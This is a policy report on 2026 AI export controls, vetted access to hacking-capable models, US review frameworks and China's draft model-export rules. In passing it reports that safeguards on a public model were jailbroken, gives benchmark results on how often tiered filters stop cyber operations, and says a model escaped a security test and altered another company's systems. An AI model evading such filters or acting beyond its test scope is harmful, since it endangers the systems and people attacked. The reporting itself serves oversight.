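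Renting makes chip controls less effective. A company in Shenzhen can use chips in Malaysia over the internet without importing any, and the data centre can reassign them to another customer without creating a customs record. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* gives the early example of iFlytek, a Chinese AI company that rented Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access a "path of least resistance" for companies that cannot import the chips.

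### Chip controls since 2022

BIS began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Its first thresholds depended partly on how fast chips exchange data with each other, which manufacturers could get around by selling chips with adjustable speeds, as CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* explains. In October 2023 BIS replaced that measure with total processing performance and performance density, and extended the licence requirement to 43 countries. The case-by-case policy of January 2026 relaxed the controls on sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200, subject to conditions. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States, and a US laboratory must test the chips. A buyer that plans to rent them out must screen its own customers, and the exporter must identify intended remote users in certain countries, according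 to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

These conditions applied to chips sold to China. They did not settle what a Chinese company could rent elsewhere.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS addressed renting in an interim final rule, a type of rule that applies while the public can still comment. It took effect on 19 November 2026, with comments open until 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which is unusual for a Commerce Department regulation. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign that the government was divided over the rule. The week before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said Commerce was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, which rents chips in Southeast Asia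 to Chinese companies.

Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows, or has reason to know, that its chips are going to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies from China, Macau or another country in Country Group D:5. A company counts if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of these countries. The data centre can be anywhere in the world.

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each. This is small compared with what a frontier model needs. At 40% of their peak speed, 760 H100s would take about a year to perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and about ten years to perform 10^26, the threshold in the old category for model weights. WilmerHale calls the limit "notably low" and notes that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a company buy more than twice as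 much without a licence.

The limit covers everything a data centre rents to companies from the listed countries, so two Chinese customers with 400 H100s each would together exceed it. BIS also counts "linked data centers" together, meaning sites whose networks let them share work and operate as one, so an operator can't stay under the limit by dividing its chips between two connected buildings. But a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators without any of them exceeding the limit. This is probably the best argument for a low limit, since a higher one would let the company rent more in this way.

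If, after the sale, a data centre begins renting more than 12 million TPP to companies from the listed countries, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country, which requires a licence even though the chips have not moved. Whoever has the chips must obtain the licence, even an operator that played no part in importing them. A supplier that ships without a licence has to warn the buyer about this requirement.

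Suppliers must also obtain records of how the data centre checks its customers. These records must cover whether anyone in the listed countries directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use.

According to Holland & Knight, the rule also covers computing power rented to a company elsewhere that trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. A data centre may therefore have to check its customers' clients as well as its customers. It can look up who owns a customer, but it will often have no good way to find out whom that customer serves.

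### A Malaysian data centre

Suppose a Malaysian-owned data centre had 4,000 H100s before the rule appeared. Its three largest customers rent 2,800 of them, and local firms rent the rest.

| Customer | H100s rented | Counts towards the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian bank | 2,000 | No |
| Games company in Kuala Lumpur with a parent in Shenzhen | 500 | Yes, because of the parent |
| Singaporean start-up training a model for a Chinese retailer | 300 | Yes, because of the retailer |

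The 800 chips that count have a combined TPP of about 12.6 million, so the data centre is over the limit. In its guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS said that genuine data-centre operators did not have to stop using their chips "until further notice". Under the November rule, the Malaysian operator has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if it wants to keep serving these customers at the same level. It could instead reduce their share to 750 chips, or about 11.9 million TPP, which is just under the limit.

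If the start-up later rents 100 more chips at a connected site in Indonesia, that would put the operator over the limit again. The operator would be responsible for noticing this and would need a licence before providing the extra capacity.

The operator might face fewer restrictions if the games company used its 500 chips only to recommend products. BIS exempts computing power used exclusively for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks or suggests products, services or content, if someone files a report. A chatbot that writes replies to shoppers would not qualify, because it generates new content. It isn't entirely clear how the exemption works when a data centre also serves other Chinese customers, and Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) lists the exemption's details among the rule's open questions.

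Suppose the operator orders another 1,000 H100s. The supplier needs a licence regardless of how the data centre's customers use them, because BIS now requires one for advanced chips sent to Malaysia. It imposed the same requirement on shipments to Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will divert chips to prohibited users. BIS considers applications for these five countries case by case, taking into account how well each enforces export controls and cooperates with the United States. Legal 500 counts about 45 countries for which exporters now need licences of this kind.

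A neighbouring American-owned data centre could receive the chips without this destination licence if the supplier sent BIS monthly reports on the parties, products and quantities. But the data centre would still be subject to the limit on renting computing power to Chinese companies.

The United Arab Emirates has better terms. BIS eased its controls on the country in July 2026. Most shipments there need a licence, but BIS reviews applications with a presumption of approval. Buyers on an approved list need no licence if all the users are also on the list. The data-centre limit still applies.

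BIS also reviews applications under the data-centre limit case by case. A Chinese company might therefore obtain permission to rent chips above the January policy's performance limit in Malaysia, even though BIS still presumes that it will refuse applications to sell the company those chips.

### The dispute over authority

The rule seems to depart from BIS's 2009 opinion that renting out computing power falls outside the EAR, which cloud companies had relied on for years. BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would let it regulate foreigners' use of controlled items over the internet. The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, but the Senate has not. Its House sponsor, the New York Republican Mike Lawler, argued that physical export controls do not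 apply to remote access. If he was right, BIS would seem to need the bill to regulate remote access.

The government answers that the November rule controls hardware. BIS has long been able to require a licence because of what a buyer intends to do with a product, and it presents renting to a Chinese company as a prohibited use. This argument is strong for new shipments, where a supplier sends chips abroad, but weaker for chips already in a data centre. In the Malaysian example, the machines stay in place under the same owner, and only the customer changes. To call this a "transfer", BIS has to treat a new use of a machine as if someone had handed the machine over. WilmerHale also notes that BIS does not identify which legal prohibition requires existing data centres to get a licence within 90 days. The stated penalty for not doing so is "future export restrictions", which could be serious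 for an operator that needs to buy newer chips.

BIS also claimed that some past rentals were already illegal. An older regulation requires a licence to export advanced chips "for" a company from China or another listed country. BIS now says this requirement has always applied when such a company was the main remote user, with more than half of a data centre's computing power. It says companies in violation should report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the government's claims about past deployments "contestable". An operator that relied on the 2009 opinion would have good reason to object.

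In November, Nvidia reportedly told data-centre operators that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies (Tom's Hardware, *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*). That would keep an operator within the older regulation as BIS interprets it, but not necessarily within the new limit. A data centre with 10,000 H100s could follow Nvidia's instruction and still rent 4,900 to Chinese companies, more than six times what the new rule allows without a licence.

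The Remote Access Security Act would confirm the November rule and go further. The rule applies to chips exported from the United States or moved abroad, so it does not seem to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. The bill could cover that company because it concerns access itself. Four senators from both parties have sponsored a Senate version, but it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

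### Objections and the case for the rule

Many of the early objections come from law firms that advise chip suppliers and data centres. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider commenting to BIS on the 12 million TPP limit and how linked sites count towards it. Legal 500 points out that BIS has not said how it will judge applications or what happens to a data centre still waiting for an answer after 90 days. This uncertainty may deter a customer from signing a two-year contract for chips that it could lose in February.

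The rule also affects companies outside the rental business. BIS tightened its checks on the designers who order advanced chips from factories, partly to stop Chinese companies from having chips made abroad. Holland & Knight warns that Israeli designers cannot qualify for the new "authorized" status and will face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

A broader objection is that restricting cloud services could hurt American companies as well as Chinese ones. The American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* made this argument about the Remote Access Security Act and a related bill, saying they would probably limit AI development in the United States. China's foreign ministry called the November rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and promised to protect China's interests, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access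 to U.S. AI tech*. The complaint about jurisdiction has some merit, since the rule can require a Malaysian company to get American permission to serve a customer in Malaysia.

The best argument for the rule is that it is difficult to defend the chip controls while allowing unlimited renting. If the United States has a good reason to stop a Chinese company from buying a thousand advanced chips, the same reason applies when the company rents them abroad to train the same model. Those who think the chip controls are a mistake will dislike the extension too. BIS also left room for ordinary business through the recommender exemption, the limit itself and the possibility of a licence.

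Enforcement will depend heavily on the countries where the chips are. BIS can cut off a dishonest operator's future supplies, and Commerce has said it may impose import restrictions in response to countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Malaysia's trade minister has also said data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use. These figures would help inspectors find missing chips, because 760 H100s at full power use about half a megawatt before cooling. Inspectors would still need the operator's customer records to see who was renting the chips.

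## Vetted access and staged release

The developer of a hosted model has its own customer records, so it can check people before it serves them and let some of them do more than others. Inspectors who want to know who is using a chip have to ask the data centre for its customer records, because the chip doesn't show who is renting it. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both used vetted access for models they considered too good at hacking to offer to everyone, and by the summer the US government was taking part in the decisions.

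### Choosing the first users of Mythos

A vetted-access programme starts with a judgement that a model is too capable for general release. Anthropic reached that judgement about Claude Mythos Preview by running it on real software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. The model also developed exploits for many of the flaws, mostly without human help.

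Project Glasswing, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, gave the model to organisations that could fix such flaws. The 12 founding organisations included Anthropic, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. On 2 June it announced about 150 more organisations, based in more than 15 countries.

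Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the main criterion for access, which is that a successful attack on the organisation's code could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new organisation also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

This is a sensible way to allocate a small number of places. One repair to Linux protects everyone who runs it, including a hospital in Leeds that would not have qualified for access. But the criterion favours large companies, some of which sell security products. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were founding partners, while most of their smaller competitors had to wait. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that access to models has become a source of competitive advantage in the industry,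 alongside talent and data.

Outsiders also can't check most of the choices about who gets access. Anthropic declined to name the organisations it added in June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), which puts the total number with access at about 200. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, were among the recipients. Secrecy may protect members from attackers who want to steal their access, but it makes favouritism hard to detect.

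### From invitation to application

In June Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need tools like these. Glasswing's 200 members were at most about 0.1% of these, and no company could choose the rest one by one. On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which takes applications. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that its public models block most cybersecurity work, so defenders need a way to unblock some of it.

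Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes the programme's three tiers. Anthropic tested its safeguards with Claude Opus 5.5 on a benchmark of multi-stage cyber operations, running 50 trials at each of the first three levels below.

| Level | Who can apply | Main uses | Review | Benchmark result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verification | Anyone | Reviewing code, patching known flaws | None | Filters stopped all 50 trials at the first prompt |
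| Defense Access | Security teams, open-source maintainers, individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | A few days | Filters interrupted 46 trials; 4 succeeded |
| Red Team Access | Security testing firms and organisations' own testers; no individuals | Simulated attacks on systems they may lawfully test | A few weeks | No interruptions; 34 trials succeeded |
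| Specialized Access | A limited group authorised to test power grids, interbank transfers and similar systems | The same, with the fewest blocks | Joint review with the US government | 67.6% success with no safeguards |

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) points out that the Red Team result of 68% is practically the same as the result with no safeguards. Filters still block some requests at this level, such as those to deploy ransomware, but the benchmark apparently contains none of these. So for most hacking tasks, protection against a dishonest Red Team member depends on vetting before admission and monitoring afterwards. The benchmark also doesn't show how often the Defense Access filters interrupt legitimate work, which was Hugging Face's problem in July.

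Anthropic tells applicants that its usage policy still applies in full at every tier. After the June export order, the company changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect data on users' citizenship and nationality, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. That data would help it obey another such order, but wouldn't show whether a user has permission to attack a particular network.

Monitoring is harder to arrange because security teams handle secrets. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* sets a default of keeping data for 30 days, and that data could include an unpatched flaw in the customer's own systems. The company plans to let customers keep the data in their own cloud storage while its software checks for misuse there. Until that is ready, eligible customers can keep any existing agreement that Anthropic stores none of their data. This is a considerable concession, because if a thief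 used such a customer's account, Anthropic would have no stored conversations to search.

Price also limits access. After the launch credits, Mythos Preview was to cost $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, while Mythos 5.2 costs $8 and $40. A scan that reads 100 million tokens and writes 10 million therefore costs $1,200 instead of $3,750. Some open-source projects cannot afford even this. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a $35 million fund of credits for organisations that help their maintainers.

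Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. The count is rough because it comes from a survey of only some partners, who classified their findings differently, and it is little evidence of how much safer anyone became. On 8 October Anthropic (2026) conceded that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. It had already said in June that verifying, disclosing and patching flaws was the bottleneck. Early access helps defenders only if they have enough engineers to use the extra time.

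### GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview on its own initiative. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 openly, but at the government's request it offered only a limited preview on 26 June, two weeks after the order to Anthropic. The preview was for a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", according to the announcement quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Twelve days later, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch.

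It isn't clear how much say officials had in choosing the customers, since a company can share a list of names without asking for approval. HSF Kramer, summarising press reports from June, writes that the government asked OpenAI to start with "approved organizations", but does not say who approved them. The difference between sharing names and seeking approval may have been small in practice, because OpenAI was unlikely to insist on a customer officials objected to so soon after they had forced a competitor's models offline.

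OpenAI restricted certain functions of GPT-6 Astra instead of the whole model. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it described Astra as its first model at the "Critical" cybersecurity level of its own safety framework. Axios reported that month that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

Anthropic now does something similar, since the restricted Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. This gives ordinary users most of the benefit of a strong model, but vetting keeps outsiders from the dangerous functions only as long as the public version's filters hold. While Mythos Preview had no public counterpart, outsiders had no version of it to jailbreak. In June, Amazon's researchers got past the safeguards on Fable 5, which anyone could use.

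### The executive order and the unpublished framework

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June, ten days before the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), he had rejected a more extensive draft on 21 May, hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns.

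The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of the models' hacking abilities. It also directs officials to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model, and work with officials to choose those partners.

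The 30 days cover only the government's early access. The order sets no limit on the partner stage, so a developer that allowed another month for it would keep a finished model off the market for two months. Industry representatives had argued that a longer government window would slow product releases, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* by EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education.

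The order also addresses Glasswing's preference for large organisations by directing federal agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. However, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing budgets, so it is unclear who would pay.

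The administration reportedly finalised the framework in early August but declined to publish it. The framework apparently excludes open-weight models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes this partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a group representing start-ups. The campaign opposed possible restrictions on Chinese open models, and he thinks it achieved too much. The executive order itself does not require the exclusion.

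MacCarthy's best example is Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1, a closed model, reached the internet during a security test because of a testing company's mistake, and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, which would apparently exempt it from the review. That exemption is backwards if the review is meant to find problems while the developer can still act on them. Some of his other arguments are weaker, such as his point that people can also strip the safeguards from closed models through fine-tuning. The company hosting a closed model can watch for this and stop it.

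A voluntary American review would still miss many open models, because Chinese developers have little reason to take part. Testing an open model with its safeguards in place would not be enough either. Both are reasons to design a different test for open models. Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 showed that vetted partners can examine a model before its developer publishes the weights.

### Licensing without a statute

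The order says it does not authorise mandatory licensing of AI models. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, argues that the administration created a licensing system anyway. It says officials now decide what standards a frontier model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can have it, without a law from Congress giving them this power. The export order against Anthropic showed other companies what might happen if they refused a request, and OpenAI then delayed GPT-5.6 when asked.

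The Center for American Progress worries most about secret favouritism. For example, officials could approve the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart. The think tank accepts that another administration might also have acted against Mythos, and it gives no evidence that such favouritism has happened. But without published rules, outsiders would struggle to find out if it had.

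A real export licence is legally required. The seller of H100s in the earlier example may not ship them without approval, whereas nothing forbade OpenAI from launching GPT-5.6 on 26 June. But the rules are clearer for the chip seller, which can look up the item and the threshold and knows what standard of review to expect. OpenAI had to guess what would satisfy officials and what they would do if it went ahead. Cooperating did not guarantee protection from government action either, since Anthropic had given the government a preview of its model before the June order.

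The informal approach is fast. Officials finished the framework about two months after the order, while the House Science Committee's AI bills were still waiting for a floor vote in mid-September. The NSA can also revise its tests when a new kind of model appears, without waiting for Congress to change a number in a statute. Companies may benefit too. Anthropic got its models back within three weeks by negotiating, and HSF Kramer suggests that other companies may find negotiating quicker than going to court.

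These advantages depend on companies doing what officials ask. The Congressional Research Service warns that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part. The government can close the gaps by threatening those that decline, but that uses the power the Center for American Progress describes. "De facto licensing" is therefore a fair description for the leading American developers of closed models. It is less accurate for the market as a whole, since open-weight models appear to be exempt and the known cases of government restriction involve two companies.

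The need for speed also doesn't explain why the framework is secret. The NSA has a good reason to keep its tests classified, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass them. It has much less reason to hide the criteria for choosing partners or the time limits on a review. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. This would keep most of the speed, because officials could still act within a day and defend the decision afterwards.

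### Tiers for open models

Open-weight developers could also sort users into tiers. Özcan and colleagues, of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, would leave most models open. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, its developer could restrict downloads to researchers with suitable credentials. dbGaP, an American genetics database, and the UK Biobank already control access in a similar way, giving sensitive health data only to approved researchers. Other users could experiment on the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment, without receiving the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any of these options.

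*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes tiers for all AI systems. The first consists of deliberately limited models for learning, which anyone may download anonymously. The second is for research and development, and users have to identify themselves as the models become more capable. The third covers models at or near the frontier, which only vetted organisations could use and which would not be available for public download.

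A regulator would score each system from 1 to 3 on its capability (C), its autonomy (A), the consequences of failure in its field (D), and its declared use and safety record (S). The highest score decides the tier:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

A small tutoring program that scores 1 on capability, field and declared use may still score 3 on autonomy if it can act for long periods with delegated authority over outside systems. That score would put it in the third tier despite its modest abilities, and the developer could not lower the tier by calling the program educational.

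Taking the highest score is cautious but works badly for models that people can download. Autonomy depends largely on the software around a model. A developer could publish the tutoring model as a simple chatbot in the first tier, and any user could then connect it to tools that would move it to the third. Toh and Jain recognise that people build agents from published models, but their scoring rule includes no method for counting what users might add.

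The proposal would also take away models that defenders already use. GLM-5.2 would probably be in the third tier, so Hugging Face could not simply have downloaded it during the July break-in. The company would have needed approval beforehand, and possibly a licence to run the model on its own machines.

### Thresholds, appeals and leaks

Each scheme has someone different set the thresholds. Anthropic sets its own, and the NSA sets the government's. Özcan and colleagues want public AI safety institutes to set them, with help from specialists in fields such as biosecurity. Toh and Jain also prefer an independent body, because developers can act quickly but without outside checks, and statutory thresholds are slow and coarse. They leave that body a great deal to decide, because their formulas require access to narrow as a model becomes more capable but don't specify at what level. Two regulators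 could therefore both follow the rules and put GLM-5.2 in different tiers.

Neither proposal sets out how a rejected user could appeal. The executive order also includes a routine clause stating that it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court against the government, though this does not cancel rights that people have under other laws. The greater difficulty is that there may be no official decision to challenge. Legion LegalTech could at least sue over a written order. But if an official merely tells OpenAI that a customer is a concern, and OpenAI leaves the customer off its list, the refusal is formally a private company's choice.

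A fair programme would give applicants written reasons and a deadline, and let someone who was not involved in the original decision review a refusal. Users could keep a lower level of access in the meantime. Anthropic already gives qualifying organisations Defense Access, a lower level, while it reviews them for Red Team Access.

A developer can close a stolen account on a hosted service, but it cannot undo the leak of a restricted download. The leak leaves it in the same position as if it had published the weights, except that the public may not know. The risk rises with the number of recipients. If each has an independent 1% chance of leaking the file in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 10% with ten recipients and about 87% with 200, the size of Glasswing in June.

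Health databases can leak too, but that mainly harms the people whose records are in them, whereas anyone with enough chips could use a stolen model against others. Even perfect tracing would identify the leaker only after the model had leaked. Özcan and colleagues still hope that better watermarking and tracing will make restricted releases more accountable, though they admit that people can get around current methods.

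Before giving a model's weights to even a few dozen researchers, a developer should test the model as if the weights were already public. A restricted download is reasonable if a leak would be harmful but tolerable, since it may delay misuse and lets researchers modify the model freely. If a leak would be catastrophic, the developer should keep the weights and have researchers work in a sandbox.

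## China's draft export rules for AI models

The US export category for model weights left out published models, and the US framework for reviewing new models apparently does too. China leads in open-weight models but may control their release more closely than the US does. On 16 October 2026, its Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed rules under which a company would need an export licence even to publish the weights of a very large model. The company would get that licence more or less automatically, but it would probably need a full review to install the same model for a single foreign customer.

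### The export catalogue

The ministries want to add these rules to the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, which China first published in 2001. Companies may not export prohibited technologies, and they need a licence to export restricted ones. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* lists earlier revisions in 2008, 2020, 2023 and 2025.

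Some of these revisions concerned industries where China had an advantage to protect. In 2020 the ministries added algorithms after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless it sold its US assets, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). In July 2025 they added several technologies for making lithium-ion batteries, which CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) interprets as a sign that China is confident it leads the world in them.

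Provincial officials handle the licences. A company applies to its province's commerce department before signing a contract, and science officials review the technology. If the department agrees, it issues a letter of intent, and the company applies for the actual licence after signing. This procedure suits a sale to a known buyer but fits awkwardly with an open release, which has no buyer or contract.

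Few companies seem to apply. Mondaq's *全球监管变局下中国科技企业出海合规*, a 2025 legal analysis, notes that the catalogue's entry on personalised recommendations could cover algorithms that many internet companies use, yet officials had formally reviewed few such cases. Officials decide case by case and do not publish the results, and a company's fame or market share may influence them. The catalogue's wording is therefore an imperfect guide to what they enforce.

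### What the draft would ban or restrict

The draft would add 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and solar power, prohibiting the export of 14 and restricting the export of 26. Of the 23 AI technologies, six would be prohibited and 17 restricted.

Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) describes the main AI bans in the draft. Companies could not export large models that are trained on China's "core data", its most sensitive class of national data, and offered as services. Nor could they export high-performance agents used in defence, core government systems or critical infrastructure, or AI that writes malicious code that can attack such systems. The draft would also ban exports of certain systems that check whether media are authentic.

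The restricted list includes AI-assisted vulnerability discovery, some agents, and design technology for advanced AI and memory chips. AI that finds flaws would need an export licence, while AI that writes code to exploit them could fall under an export ban, but the two may be hard to separate. In June, Anthropic's Fable 5 did both when Amazon's researchers asked it to fix a codebase.

### When a large model would need a licence

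Two separate entries restrict large models. One covers models that a company offers as a service after training them on "important data", which China's cyberspace regulator broadly defines as information whose leak may endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. The other covers the core technology of any large model that meets at least one of three conditions:

- It reaches 10^26 operations, the same figure as in the US category 4E091.
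- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on some recognised measure.

A model needs a licence if it falls under either entry. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Chinese law firm, treats important data as a separate entry and the three conditions as alternatives. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, also concludes that meeting any one of the three is enough. These closer readings contradict a Bloomberg report, carried by The Straits Times, that combined the two entries as if the size and ranking tests applied only to models trained on important data.

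A model with 2.4 trillion parameters would thus need a licence even if its developer had used no important data. A model with 30 billion parameters would also need one if important data made up 1% of its training data. Cutting that share to 0.05% would not by itself remove the requirement, because the draft exempts a model with up to 0.1% important data only if the data did not substantially improve core research and development abilities in the field concerned, the developer took the necessary security measures, and the model's answers do not reproduce the data. The draft also exempts important data that is lawfully available to the public. A model over the size limit would still need a licence even if it met either exception.

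Besides the finished weights, "core technology" includes key checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, architecture design, and methods for training a model or running it faster, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal. Most Chinese developers publish their weights but keep their training code private, so these rules could matter most for the parts that an open release leaves out.

The parameter test would cover more Chinese models than the computing test. ChinaTalk, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, found four Chinese models with more than 2 trillion parameters, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. As of 20 October, no released Chinese model had been trained with 10^26 operations, and the largest training runs had used about a fifth of that. Chinese laboratories are short of chips, so they often build very large models that use only a small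 part of the network for each token. One of the four, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, has 2.4 trillion parameters but, judging by its name, uses 95 billion for each token. By the usual estimate, Alibaba would have had to train it on about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations.

A company could, however, avoid this test by stopping at 1.9 trillion parameters, though the ranking test might still cover its model. For rankings, the draft refers to public evaluations by mainstream Chinese and foreign testing organisations and large platforms, but it doesn't name a ranking body. The criteria include overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide usage, safety and training efficiency. A model like GLM-5.2, which is far below the size limit, could therefore need a licence because it was popular, or even because it scored well on safety.

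Rankings also change quickly, so a company could sign a contract while its model was ranked eleventh and need a licence by the delivery date. The threshold in the US category 4E091 also moved, but only upwards, whereas a model's ranking can rise or fall.

### Publishing, hosting and deploying abroad

IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reproduces the Commerce Ministry's answers on how the draft would apply to different business models. The ministry's main test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. It does not count foreign customers' use of a model through an app or API as an export, because those customers do not receive the technology. BIS reasoned similarly about cloud software in 2014, but the June order to Anthropic treated access itself as the export.

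Suppose a Chinese company builds a new model with 2.4 trillion parameters without training it on any core or important data, and the hospital in Leeds wants to use it for discharge letters. The company could provide the model in several ways.

| What the company does | Export of restricted technology? | What it would need under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes the weights | Yes | An automatic licence or similar simplified procedure |
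| Runs the model in China and offers it through an app or API | No | No export licence |
| Runs it in its own data centre abroad | Yes | An automatic licence or similar simplified procedure |
| Runs it on a foreign cloud company's servers | Yes | Probably an ordinary licence |
| Installs it on the hospital's own machines | Yes | An ordinary licence |

The hosted service is the easiest option for the company under these rules, but the hospital might not want to send patients' notes to China. Chinese and foreign data laws would still apply. Running the model in a company-owned data centre abroad would avoid sending the notes to servers in China, but it would require an extra filing.

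The treatment of models hosted on a foreign company's cloud is the least certain. The ministry offers automatic licences for a company's own overseas cloud "and similar situations" in which it considers the risk controllable. A Chinese company that rents servers from Amazon may keep control of its model, so it could argue that it qualifies. That argument would be weaker if Amazon held the weights and sold access itself.

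The draft rules exclude technology that is already public, so once a company has published its model's weights, a hospital abroad can download and run them without a Chinese licence. A company could therefore release its model to the whole world more easily than it could sell a private copy to one hospital. The exclusion fits the government's wish to promote open source, but it does little to keep capable models away from criminals.

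The automatic licence still gives officials a record of each release and possibly a chance to stop one, though how much of a chance depends on details that the ministries have not fully published. The simplified procedure presumably does not cover banned technologies, so a developer could not use it to publish a model trained on core data. It is less clear whether the developer could host such a model for foreigners, because the ministry mentions only restricted models in its exemption for hosted services.

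### Registration before the rules are final

The proposed bans and licences are not yet in force, but a registration duty has applied since 16 October. A company must register on the Commerce Ministry's online system before exporting any of the 40 technologies. The duty applies if the company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, comes under foreign control, or is told to register by the ministry. It also covers exports that were already under way on 16 October.

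Under the draft, a company must report the export but doesn't have to wait for approval, as it would with a licence. It must decide for itself whether its technology is on the list. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with a similar interim duty, and thinks the ministry is collecting data to help it decide what to license.

The rule on foreign owners has a recent precedent. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese AI agent start-up that had moved to Singapore, and the Chinese government later had the deal reversed after a security review. Under the new duty, the parties to a similar deal involving listed technology would have to register first. Once the draft is final, they might also need an export licence.

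The draft is less clear on whether a company must register an open release. An open licence lets people abroad use the weights, which seems to fit one of the listed cases. ChinaTalk notes that the form also covers exports made without a contract, which may mean open releases or code shared within a corporate group. Until the ministry clarifies this, a cautious developer would probably register before uploading a model that meets one of the tests.

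Comments on the draft closed on 15 November, and there was no sign of a final catalogue in the following days. Earlier revisions took months. In *关于《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》修订公开征求意见的通知* (2022), China's Ministry of Commerce invited comments until 28 January 2023, but the final text appeared only that December. The ministries consulted on a revision covering battery technology in January 2025 and completed it in July.

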